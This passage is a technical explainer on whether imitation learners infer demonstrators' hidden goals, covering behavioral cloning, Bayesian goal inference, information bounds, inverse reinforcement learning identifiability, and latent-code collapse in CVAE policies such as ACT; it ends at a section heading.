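# Do demonstrations with mixed goals make an imitator infer the goal?

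## What changes for an imitator when demonstrators want different things?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model, the imitator, learns to act from recordings of a person or program, the demonstrator. It needs only examples, whereas reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs a reward that scores each attempt. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained a three-layer neural network to follow roads by choosing a direction of travel from camera and laser range finder images. Today, large-scale robot control relies mainly on imitation, as Park and Levine note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026).

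Large sets of demonstrations rarely come from people who all wanted the same thing. At a junction, one driver turns left to go home and another turns right to go to work. The log records camera images and steering angles but not destinations, so the destination is a hidden goal, one that shapes the actions but is never given to the imitator. An imitator trained on both drivers might learn to infer from their earlier driving where each is heading. This would be goal inference, or forming a probability distribution over the goals that could have produced the observed behavior. Or it might learn only that about half of all drivers turn left here. Which of the two lowers the training loss depends on what the imitator receives as input and how much a demonstrator's behavior reveals about the goal before the goal matters.

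### Behavioral cloning

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$ of the world. Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to get one from recordings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as supervised learning, the same procedure that trains an image classifier: the state is the question, the demonstrator's action is the right answer, and nothing in the model stands for a reward. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

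$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs, and the loss is the average penalty over them. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty for a pair is about 0.07 bits if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.95, 1 bit if it gave 0.5, and infinite if it gave zero.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) that, with unlimited data, minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrators' distribution of actions and the policy's. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible cloner therefore reproduces how often the demonstrators take each action in each state, regardless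 of their reasons for acting.

*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), writes the same loss with the history so far and a description of the task as inputs, instead of the present state alone. What changes for an imitator when demonstrators want different things depends largely on whether it has either of these inputs.

### A mixture of goals

The standard account of mixed data runs as follows. At the start of an episode chance picks a goal $g$ with probability $p(g)$, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. The demonstrator knows the goal and chooses each action from $\pi_E(a \mid s, g)$, a policy that depends on it. The world then moves to the next state. The recorder keeps the states and actions and discards $g$. A recorded trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ actions thus has probability

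$$p(\tau) = \sum_g p(g)\, p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t, g)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $P$ describes how the world responds. The sum over $g$ is there because any of the goals might lie behind the recording.

Several lines of work use this model under different names. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call the hidden quantity a context and let it affect the world's responses as well as the demonstrator's choices. In *InfoGAIL* (2017), Li, Song and Ermon use it to select one policy from a mixture of experts, and they mean it to represent skill, habit and preferred strategy more than destinations. The equation requires only that $g$ differ between trajectories and stay constant within each one, so a method that recovers $g$ from the data may have recovered a person's temperament rather than a goal.

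The model also fits text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a training set of documents that were each written for a purpose but contain no direct evidence of the author's state of mind. He argues that a model predicting the next word can still infer properties of the likely author, including goals. A language model has an advantage here over the many robot policies that receive only the current observation, because its input includes the text so far.

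### The corridor

In an artificial example, a demonstrator wants to leave a building by either the left or the right exit, and the two goals are equally likely. It first leans toward the side of its goal with probability 0.9, and toward the other side otherwise. It then returns to a shared corridor, where its position is the same for both goals. At the far end, it turns toward its goal with probability 0.95, and the wrong way otherwise. Given the goal, errors in the lean and the turn are independent. The recording includes all three steps.

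Suppose now that the imitator's only input is the current state. The policy with the lowest loss is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g \mid s)\, \pi_E(a \mid s, g)$$

an average of the goal-specific policies, in which each goal counts in proportion to its share of the recorded visits to that state. At the end of the corridor the shares are equal, so the probability of a left turn is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. No other policy with that input does better. Yet demonstrators' leans and turns go together, because one goal drives both, and this imitator's do not: it tosses one coin for the lean and a fresh coin for the turn.

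In a side passage that only left-goers enter, $p(g \mid s)$ would put all the weight on the left goal, so the current state alone would be enough to identify the goal. The example returns everyone to a common corridor so that the current state no longer reveals the goal. The next section calculates how much the lean then helps to predict the turn.

On a real road, an imitator that chooses between directions at random can choose again at every time step. Pomerleau had seen a similar problem with his road follower, which at a fork could output two widely different directions, one for each branch. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) quote his description of the result: "often an oscillation in the dictated travel direction". They add that even an imitator that turned cleanly and never crashed would wander the streets, because it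 would choose arbitrarily at intersections.

### When the average is an action nobody took

The policy $\pi^*$ averages action probabilities, so every action it produces is one that some demonstrator took in that state. Imitation of mixed data fails most visibly when a cruder cloner averages the actions themselves.

Many cloners for continuous actions output a single number, such as a steering angle, and are trained to minimize its squared distance from the recorded one. The best output for any state is then the mean of the actions recorded there. If a left turn is coded as −1 and a right turn as +1, demonstrators in the corridor who want the right exit average +0.9, those who want the left exit average −0.9, and the pooled mean is 0, which leads straight into the wall between the exits. *Mixture Density Networks*, an early work on networks that predict whole distributions, makes the general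 point that the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, give the standard example, in which demonstrators pass a tree on the left or right with equal probability and the cloned policy drives into it. Their policy is a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action, which makes the log-likelihood loss equivalent to squared error up to constants. Fitting a single bell curve to both sides centers it on the tree. The failure comes from combining the loss with a policy that can't represent two separate choices. In the direction that cloning minimizes, KL divergence imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an action a demonstrator took, but no explicit penalty for producing actions no demonstrator took.

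*ABC* (2022) provides a clean experimental case in which demonstrations split because the goals differ. A simulated point starts in the bottom left corner of a square and heads for either the top left or the bottom right, with 1,000 demonstrations for the first target and a similar set for the second. Cloning on the combined data predicted an action of −0.07, close to the midpoint between the two modes, one of which was at 1, and earned no meaningful reward.

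In theory, a policy trained with squared error learns the mean of the demonstrated actions, but Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, note that a finite network may instead converge on one of the options and drop the other. They also tested policies on a task called Claw, in which any point inside any of the shapes in a small image is a correct action. The squared-error policy, which gives a single-valued output, made predictions that were on average 4.02 units from the nearest valid point. The average was 0.61 to 0.68 units for policies based on diffusion, which refines random noise step by step into an action.

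How much this matters outside such tests depends on how often the data contain more than one choice for the same situation. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared several kinds of output in a real car on three stretches of road where the car might swerve toward a side road. Over only nine passes each, the regression policy had a swerve rate of 89%, against 33% for a mixture-density policy, which can represent several separate options. The policies that swerved less did not need fewer human interventions over the whole route, because most of the route offered no choice. A richer output can also perform worse. When Machado and Antonelo removed the planned route from the input of a simulated car, their plain diffusion policy averaged 52 distance units at its best checkpoint, compared with 125 for the squared-error policy. A diffusion policy trained with an added regression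 loss reached 305.

Diffusion and the closely related flow matching are now the most popular forms of behavioral cloning, so driving into the tree is largely a problem with a known remedy. The remedy doesn't make the policy infer the goal, however. At the end of the corridor, a diffusion policy whose input is the current state would turn cleanly left in half of its runs and cleanly right in the other half, but it would contain no more information about anyone's goal than the policy that hit the wall.

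### Goal, style, outcome, mode

Discussions of mixed demonstrations often confuse a demonstrator's goal, their style, and the outcome. Suppose a guest and a host both reach for a cup on a kitchen table. The guest wants to drink and the host wants to clear up, so their goals differ. The host does everything briskly and with the left hand, which is style, the way a person pursues any goal. The outcome is what happens to the cup. It may reach the dishwasher, or it may slip and break on the floor, which neither of them wanted.

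Demonstrators grasp either the handle or the rim, and almost never anywhere in between, so their actions in that situation form two clusters, or modes. These modes are a property of the pooled recordings, not of any one person. Gao and colleagues use this grasp as an example of valid strategies whose average is invalid.

The handle cluster indicates that someone wants to drink only to the extent that drinkers favor the handle more than people clearing the table do. If both groups choose on a whim, the clusters are just as sharp but carry no information about the goal. Datres and colleagues define modes purely by the separation between sets of actions in the same state, and they name differing styles, equally good choices and unobserved factors as possible causes. Finding two modes is therefore no evidence of two goals. Outcomes can also mislead. One right-goer in twenty in the corridor leaves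 by the left exit, so inferring the goal from the exit would be wrong in 5% of trajectories.

Demonstrators can also differ in skill, which calls for different treatment. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), the demonstrators vary in expertise but share one optimal policy, so the task is to recover that policy from flawed data. A demonstrator who wants to go left and one who wants to go right share no such policy, and neither's behavior is a poor version of the other's.

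### What the imitator can know

Sometimes the imitator receives the goal as an input, which makes its policy goal-conditioned. Codevilla and colleagues had a driver press a button before each intersection to indicate left, right or straight on, and trained a network on images, actions and these commands. Over 50 trips in the simulated town where the training data came from, the network reached the destination 88% of the time, compared with 20% for the same kind of imitation without commands. The form of the input mattered a great deal. A network that received an accurate arrow toward the destination, but no turn commands, succeeded in only 24% of trips and tended to leave the road for a shortcut.

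In other cases nobody tells the imitator the goal, but it can infer the goal from the history. The lean in the corridor is evidence of this kind, but only if a demonstrator did the leaning. Swamy and colleagues study problems in which the evidence builds up over an episode. In their simplest problem, the demonstrator knows which of several levers is correct, while the imitator gets only a right-or-wrong signal after each pull, and that signal is false at a fixed rate. After enough pulls, the imitator can normally identify the correct lever. However, an imitator with access to the history may still use it badly. In simulated robot tasks with an endless supply of fresh data, Park and Levine found that policies given the recent past as input fitted the demonstrations better but could still perform worse.

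Sometimes an imitator cannot infer the goal. If the lever signal is false exactly half of the time, it carries no information about the goal, and no training method can help. The imitator also can do no better than even odds on the first lean in the corridor, because nothing precedes it. A larger network or more recordings would not change that, because the input does not reveal the goal. Three moments of one short episode can thus differ in what an imitator can infer, so a claim that it "infers goals" needs to specify the moment and the input.

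Some demonstrator pursued each of the goals discussed so far. The corridor recordings include both left and right goals, but no trajectory is labeled with its goal. *GRAIL* (2026) instead starts with demonstrations already sorted by goal, trains one policy per goal, and assigns a new trajectory to the goal whose policy explains it best. Because its list of goals is finite, it would assign a listed goal even to a demonstrator who wanted something else.

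A goal that no training trajectory pursued is unseen, which is different from a goal whose label is hidden. If the corridor also has a hatch in the floor that nobody in the recordings headed for, the goal of leaving by the hatch has probability zero in the mixture, and the cloning loss doesn't depend on what the imitator would do if it had that goal. Even recovering the two hidden labels perfectly would not determine how the imitator behaves in that case.

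## When does better prediction require inferring the goal?

An imitator that receives the history can use the lean to predict better than chance at the end of the corridor. The mixture of goals determines how much better, but not whether the imitator must infer a goal to achieve this.

### The best predictor

Let $h$ be the history, meaning every state and action before the present state $s$. The probability of the next action is a sum over the goals that might lie behind it:

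$$p(a \mid s, h) = \sum_g p(g \mid s, h)\, p(a \mid s, g, h)$$

In the standard account, a demonstrator acts on the state and the goal alone. Once those two are known, the history adds nothing, and the last factor is simply the demonstrator's policy. The predictor with the lowest loss is therefore

$$\pi^*(a \mid s, h) = \sum_g p(g \mid s, h)\, \pi_E(a \mid s, g)$$

This is the same average of goal-specific policies as before, except that the weight on each goal now depends on what the demonstrator has done so far. Bayes' rule gives the weights at step $t$:

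$$p(g \mid s_t, h_t) \propto p(g) \prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Each past action multiplies a goal's weight by the action's probability under that goal. The probabilities of the world's responses cancel because they don't depend on the goal. Swamy and colleagues use the same formula but keep these probabilities, because their hidden context can also change how the world responds.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) states the general principle that predicting each item of a sequence from everything before it is optimal on average under the logarithmic loss. If latent variables such as an expert's intentions govern the sequence, this amounts to Bayesian prediction. The principle applies to an onlooker who predicts a demonstrator, but not to an imitator whose own actions have entered the history.

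### What the history is worth

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here $I(A;G \mid S)$ is how many bits lower an imitator's best possible loss would be if it were given the goal as well as the state.

To find how much of this the history can supply, consider what the goal and the history together reveal about the action, $I(A; G, H \mid S)$. Adding the goal first and the history second gives $I(A;G \mid S) + I(A;H \mid S,G)$, and the second term is zero because the demonstrator acts on state and goal alone. Adding them in the opposite order gives $I(A;H \mid S) + I(A;G \mid S,H)$. The two totals must be equal, so

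$$I(A;G \mid S) = I(A;H \mid S) + I(A;G \mid S,H)$$

The term $I(A;H \mid S)$ is the reduction in loss available from the history. The term $I(A;G \mid S,H)$ is what the imitator would still gain from being told the goal, however well it used the history. (When Datres and colleagues bound the information in a latent variable, they mean a variable inside the model, not the demonstrator's goal.)

After the demonstrator leans right in the corridor, the right-hand goal has probability 0.9. Since turns match the goal 95% of the time, the probability of a right turn is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A predictor that assigns this probability has an average loss of 0.58 bits. The loss would fall further if the demonstrator leaned two or three times instead of once, independently and with the same reliability.

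| Imitator's input at the turn | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|
| State only | 1 bit |
| State and one lean | 0.58 bits |
| State and two leans | 0.45 bits |
| State and three leans | 0.37 bits |
| State and goal | 0.29 bits |

With one lean, knowing the goal would reduce the loss by 0.71 bits. An imitator can get 0.42 bits of that reduction from the history, but not the other 0.30 (the figures are rounded). The remaining 0.29 bits of loss come from demonstrators turning the wrong way by mistake, which an imitator couldn't predict even if it knew the goal.

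These figures are averages, and using the history makes some predictions worse. One demonstrator in ten leans away from its goal. For those demonstrators, an imitator that uses the lean has an expected loss of about 2.7 bits at the turn, compared with 1 bit for an imitator that ignores it. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in transformers, the networks behind most language models. They trained transformers on sequences of flips of coins with different biases, then tested them on a fair coin. The loss rose at first, because the early flips looked like those of a biased coin, and fell only later.

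The gain can also be small when averaged over a whole recording. If a recording has 200 actions and only the turn depends on the goal in this way, using the lean lowers the average loss per action by about 0.002 bits.

The split also fails if demonstrators have habits. A driver who has just braked tends to keep braking whatever the destination, so $I(A;H \mid S,G)$ is above zero, and knowing the history can improve prediction more than knowing the goal. A lower loss with history is therefore not enough to show that the imitator infers the goal.

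### Rules without a goal

The imitator can reach 0.58 bits without any general notion of a goal. The rule "turn the way you leaned, with probability 0.86" gives the same probabilities as the Bayesian predictor after every history, so it has the same loss. Training on the loss constrains the model's outputs but not how it computes them. In this corridor, training therefore forces the imitator to use the lean, but not to infer the goal.

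Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on text generated from two sources, one in which "Mr." is always followed by "Dursley" and one in which it is always followed by "Wonka". The trained transformers were uncertain at the first name and confident at later ones. Riechers and colleagues attribute this to an induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier "Mr." and copies the word after it. Copying requires no representation of the source, although the behavior can be described as inferring the source. A recurrent network showed the same abrupt improvement during training as the transformers, even though it has no attention.

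The case for a shared goal variable is stronger when the goal affects many choices. Suppose demonstrators have one of two goals, one on the left side of a building and one on the right, and tend to choose the side of their goal at each of 20 places. A separate rule for each pair of places, such as "left at the third, so left at the eleventh", makes 190 rules, and these still don't determine what to predict when five earlier choices were left and three were right. A table with an entry for every possible history would, but it would need $2^{19}$, or 524,288, entries for the last choice alone, and few datasets would fill them. With a shared variable for the two goals, 20 numbers are enough, one for how strongly the goal affects the choice at each place. The imitator uses each number to predict the choice at that place and then to update the variable after seeing the choice.

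A rule that predicts well enough can amount to goal inference. If every lean has reliability 0.9, the log-odds that the goal is the right exit are the number of right leans minus the number of left leans, multiplied by 3.17 bits. An imitator that keeps this tally has computed the posterior over the two goals. But it may have no concept of an exit or of a person wanting something, and the tally alone would not be enough for it to find its way to the left exit from an unfamiliar room.

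The full table and the shared variable have equally low loss, so the case for goal inference can't rest on loss alone. It also rests on capacity and simplicity. A network of limited size, trained on limited data, has to summarize the past compactly, which favors the shared variable. Training may also tend toward simple solutions even when larger ones would fit.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that simplicity affects which strategy a network learns. They trained transformers on mixtures of tasks and modeled the results by weighing each candidate strategy's loss against its complexity. With three free parameters, their model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It also accounts for networks that first learn a strategy with a higher training loss and later abandon it. Their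 experiments on the number of tasks address the separate question of whether a network infers new goals or recognizes ones it has stored.

### What trained networks represent

Whether networks find the compact solution is an empirical matter, and most of the evidence comes from artificial data with known hidden states. A hidden Markov model produces a sequence by moving among hidden states and emitting a symbol at each move. The mixture of goals fits this description if one part of the hidden state, the goal, never changes. To predict optimally, it is enough to track the belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given the symbols so far. After a new symbol $x$, the belief state $\eta$ becomes

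$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is a row of probabilities, and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, but a predictor can treat histories that lead to the same belief state as the same, because they give the same probabilities for what follows.

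In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such sequences, then fitted a linear map from the networks' activations to the correct belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal, which they recovered from a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations.

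Their second process is more like the corridor. Left-goers and right-goers behave identically while they walk along it, so a model that kept only its prediction for the next step would lose its information about which way a walker was likely to turn just before the turn. Likewise, many of the second process's 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between activations followed distances between belief states with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. Shai and colleagues found these distinctions only when they combined the activations of all layers, because the final layer had lost some of them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 follow-up, interprets attention as the operation that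 moves information between positions to build this geometry.

Large language models show something similar on sequences that appear only in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which were designed for the study. The best linear maps from the models' activations recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different belief state, the models' predictions shifted to fit it. Using a random belief state did not have this effect.

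But the shortcut problem reappears here, because the language models' predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a rule based on the last three to five symbols. In most cases the activations contained more information than a rule based on one symbol would need, but Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the extra information affects predictions beyond the next symbol. They also selected processes with low randomness, which language models predict well.

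The clearest evidence that networks tend to learn compact representations comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single symbol at each step, without marking what each process contributed. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, whereas tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks' activations settled at about 10 dimensions, even in networks with room for all 242. When the processes were not truly separable, the networks still learned the compact version first, although it was less accurate, and expanded it later. This tendency would favor representing a hidden goal that affects many decisions, although none of these processes contains anything like a person's goal.

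Other results suggest that a network may not infer the shared variable, or may not predict better when it does. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary transformers with a version that had to compress its examples through a narrow bottleneck before receiving the query. The bottleneck prevented direct comparison between the query and the examples, and the network learned to extract the correct task variable. Both versions were about equally accurate on data like the training data. The bottleneck didn't generally help on unfamiliar data, because the rest of the network used the variable badly. When the researchers supplied the correct prediction function, performance on unfamiliar data improved greatly. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) reviews related work and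 reports that transformers represent the task variable in some settings, such as word associations, but often don't in others.

### When the pressure is zero

The pressure to use the history is $I(A;H \mid S)$, the loss it can save. When demonstrators act on state and goal alone, this can't exceed what the goal itself is worth, which in turn can't exceed the uncertainty about the goal that the state leaves, written $H(G \mid S)$:

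$$0 \le I(A;H \mid S) \le I(A;G \mid S) \le H(G \mid S)$$

If the observation reveals the goal, $H(G \mid S)$ is zero and so is every term to its left. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often implicitly identify the task. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bound to robots that receive an image and a written instruction, and tests it by training a policy without the instructions. On three parts of the LIBERO benchmark, where each scene goes with one task, this policy succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of trials, compared with 92% to 98.8% for a policy with instructions. On the fourth, where several tasks share the same scene, the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. An imitator trained only on scenes that each go with one task can do well by associating each scene with a behavior, and earlier actions would give it almost no further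 information about the task.

Goals can also remain uncertain without affecting the action. Everyone in the corridor walks forward, so $H(G \mid S)$ is a full bit there and $I(A;G \mid S)$ is zero. $I(A;G \mid S)$ is zero throughout a dataset if goals never conflict in any state they share. If left-goers and right-goers used separate buildings, or did the same thing wherever their paths crossed, the state-only policy would be optimal. Inferring the goal improves prediction only where two goals call for different actions in the same state and earlier steps give some evidence of which goal it is.

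Sometimes the recording contains that hint but the policy's input leaves it out. A policy that receives only the last second of video can't use a lean from ten seconds earlier, so $I(A;H \mid S)$ is positive for the full history but may be zero for the part the policy receives. In other cases, the recording contains no hint. Swamy and colleagues cite two "no-go" results for imitation when a hidden feature influences the expert but leaves no trace elsewhere in the state. They add that the history also doesn't help when the context keeps changing and shows for only one step, because earlier evidence is about a context that no longer applies. A demonstrator who picked a new exit at random after every step would be an example.

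### Goals that look the same in the data

Even strong pressure separates only goals that lead to different recorded behavior. Suppose the left-goers are of two kinds. Some have parked outside the left exit, and others want whichever exit is in the sun, which was the left one on every day of recording. Both kinds lean and turn with the same probabilities, so every action multiplies their weights by the same factor, and

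$$\frac{p(g_1 \mid s, h)}{p(g_2 \mid s, h)} = \frac{p(g_1)}{p(g_2)}$$

for every history, however long. A predictor that merges the two goals has exactly the same loss as one that keeps them apart. At most, the imitator can infer a class of goals that agree on the training data.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering a demonstrator's reward function from its behavior, has had this problem from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal and found that there are many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three causes: a constant reward makes every behavior optimal, rescaling a reward doesn't change which behavior is optimal, and one behavior can be optimal under two substantively different rewards, as in the example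 of the sun and the parked car.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the ambiguity for demonstrators who favor better actions but take every action with some probability. Suppose the policy $\pi$ is known perfectly. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

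produces exactly that policy, where $\lambda$ sets how random the demonstrator is and $\gamma$ how much it discounts the future. The function $v$ turns out to be the long-run value of each state to the demonstrator, and the policy places no limit on it. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers, the policy determines 30, and 10 remain free.

More data of the same kind doesn't help identify a single reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that this holds even with infinite data, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds the same ambiguity with several imperfect demonstrators. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers commonly respond by adding assumptions until only one reward fits.

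But a change in the demonstrators' circumstances can help. Cao and colleagues prove that observing demonstrators pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. For the left-goers, one day of recording with the sun on the right would begin to separate the two kinds. Without such a day, the imitator's behavior when the sun is on the right depends on the biases of its architecture and training.

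## How does a latent-variable cloner represent what the observation leaves open?

At the end of the corridor, a cloner whose only input is the current state can do no better than turn left half of the time and right the other half. A latent-variable cloner takes an extra input, $z$, which stands for whatever the observation leaves undetermined. One value of $z$, or code, produces a left turn and another produces a right turn. The recordings contain no codes, so training has to create them, and a code's meaning depends on how training creates it.

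### The conditional variational autoencoder

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) has three parts. The encoder, $q(z \mid a, s)$, takes the observation and the demonstrator's action and outputs a probability distribution over codes. The prior, $p(z \mid s)$, outputs a distribution over codes from the observation alone. The decoder, $\pi(a \mid z, s)$, turns a code and an observation into an action. In robotics, this action is often a chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions.

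Take a recording of a demonstrator turning right. The encoder receives the turn and outputs a bell curve over codes, perhaps centered on +1. Training draws a random code from that curve and passes it to the decoder, which receives the state but not the turn. The decoder's output should match the recorded turn, and any error adjusts both networks. The loss for one recorded pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid a,s)}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid z, s)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a, s)\,\|\,p(z \mid s)\big)$$

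The first term is the reconstruction error, which many robot policies replace with the average distance between the predicted and recorded actions. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for codes that differ from the prior.

The penalty is necessary because the policy has no demonstrator's action to encode when it is in use, so it draws its code from the prior instead. Without a penalty, the encoder could put right turns near code +50 and left turns near −50. Reconstruction would be perfect, but a prior centered on zero would almost never produce a code that the decoder had been trained on.

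When $\beta$ is 1, this loss is an upper bound on the ordinary cloning loss, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The bound is tight when the encoder's distribution matches the one that Bayes' rule gives:

$$p(z \mid a, s) \propto p(z \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid z, s)$$

Training therefore pushes the encoder toward Bayesian inference about the code. The formula resembles the update over goals, with a code in place of the goal. But the evidence is now the action that the decoder has to produce, whereas the update over goals used only earlier actions.

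### How much information a code needs

Datres and colleagues prove that if the demonstrations contain $K$ equally likely modes and the decoder always reproduces the demonstrated one, the code must carry at least $\log K$ nats of information about the action beyond what the observation gives. The minimum is 0.69 nats (1 bit) for two modes and 2.77 nats (4 bits) for sixteen.

The proof relies on the fact that no step in the model can restore information that an earlier step lost. The action determines the mode, the encoder computes the code from the action, and the decoder computes its output from the code. If the output's mode always matches the input's, the code must therefore identify the mode. If the policy may make mistakes, the code can carry less information about the mode. With a 10% error rate, the minimum is 0.37 nats for two modes and 0.95 for four.

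The penalty in the loss is a charge on this same information. Averaged over the data, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a, s)\,\|\,p(z \mid s)\big) = I(A;Z \mid S) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z \mid s)\big)$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the mixture of the codes the encoder gives to actions recorded in state $s$. The second part measures how far this mixture is from the prior, and a good prior can bring it to zero. The first part is the information in the code, which no prior can remove. Recovering $K$ equally likely modes therefore adds at least $\beta \log K$ to the loss.

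### Why a large weight empties the code

Training always has a cheaper option available. The encoder can ignore the action and output the prior, which makes the penalty zero, while the decoder ignores the code and gives its best single answer. This failure is posterior collapse. If the loss of the collapsed model is $C$, the model with the lowest loss can't do worse than $C$, so its penalty can't exceed $C$ either. It follows that

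$$I(A;Z \mid S) \le \frac{C}{\beta}$$

In the corridor, turns are coded as −1 and +1, so a collapsed decoder has an average error of 1 for any output between those values. A latent code that perfectly identifies the turn would remove that error but add at least $0.69\beta$ to the loss. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.44, the collapsed model has the lower loss.

Datres and colleagues tested the limit on simulated navigation tasks in which a policy has to draw a path around obstacles. One task has two valid routes. Another has four, because it involves two left-or-right choices in a row.

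| Task | $\beta$ | Information about the route in the code (nats) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes (0.69 needed) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 97% |
| | 0.1 | 0.57 | 90% |
| | 0.31 | 0.11 | 17% |
| | 0.62 | 0 | 0% |
| Four routes (1.39 needed) | 0.01 | 1.27 | 94% |
| | 0.02 | 0.86 | 73% |
| | 0.04 | 0 | 0% |

According to the limit, a policy can reproduce the right route at least 90% of the time only if $\beta$ is at most 1.25 on the first task and 0.365 on the second. The policies failed at values well below these. The limit is loose because it allows for a code that removes all of the reconstruction error, and real codes remove only some of it. On the four-route task, the code used 1.44 nats to lower the error from 0.347 to 0.307, so above a $\beta$ of about 0.03 the penalty for using the code was larger than the reduction in error.

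A very small $\beta$ can also hurt performance. At 0.001, the code on the two-route task identified the route perfectly in training, but success fell to 77%. The penalty term had grown to 2.6 nats, far more than the route required, so sampling from the prior probably produced codes that the decoder handled badly.

### ACT

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) is a widely used robot policy built on a CVAE. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) for a two-armed robot that learned tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control from about ten minutes of demonstrations. The encoder compresses the next 100 actions and the current joint positions into a code, which they call a style variable.

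ACT's default $\beta$ is 10, and Datres and colleagues warn that this is likely to produce policies with only one mode. They didn't train ACT, but Kang (2026) did in *The Latent That Never Was*. The reconstruction error in his models was about 0.09, so by the limit $C/\beta$ the code can carry at most about 0.009 nats, roughly 1% of what two equally likely modes require. His measurements agree with this. At the default weight, no dimension of the code varied appreciably with the input, and replacing the code with zeros barely changed the reconstruction error. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 made little difference.

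One possible explanation is that the demonstrations contained no hidden choice worth encoding. To test this, Kang used a program to generate 50 demonstrations in which one robot arm passed a cube to the other at a high or low point, chosen by coin flip. The first observations gave no sign of the choice. At penalty weights of 0.001 and above, the code still hardly helped. Without the penalty, the code revealed the choice every time and cut the reconstruction error early in the episode by 72%. Kang leaves open how much the information penalty, the random noise in the codes and a mismatch in how fast the two networks learn each contribute to the failure.

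ACT would be unimodal even if its code carried a lot of information. When the robot acts, ACT sets the code to zero, the prior's average, instead of drawing it from the prior, so the policy has exactly one output for each observation.

The original evidence for the encoder was that removing it cut average success on two simulated tasks from 35% to 2%. Kang could not reproduce this drop. Over ten pairs of training runs on the original images, policies with the encoder succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often than those without it (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6).

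He also didn't find a representation of style. In a model trained without the penalty, the code predicted the average speed of its own chunk fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.61. It didn't predict the timing, speed, smoothness or path length of the whole demonstration, where the best $R^2$ after the same amount of training was 0.002. So a code can be very useful for reconstruction while describing only the next two seconds of movement.

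### Codes from a fixed list

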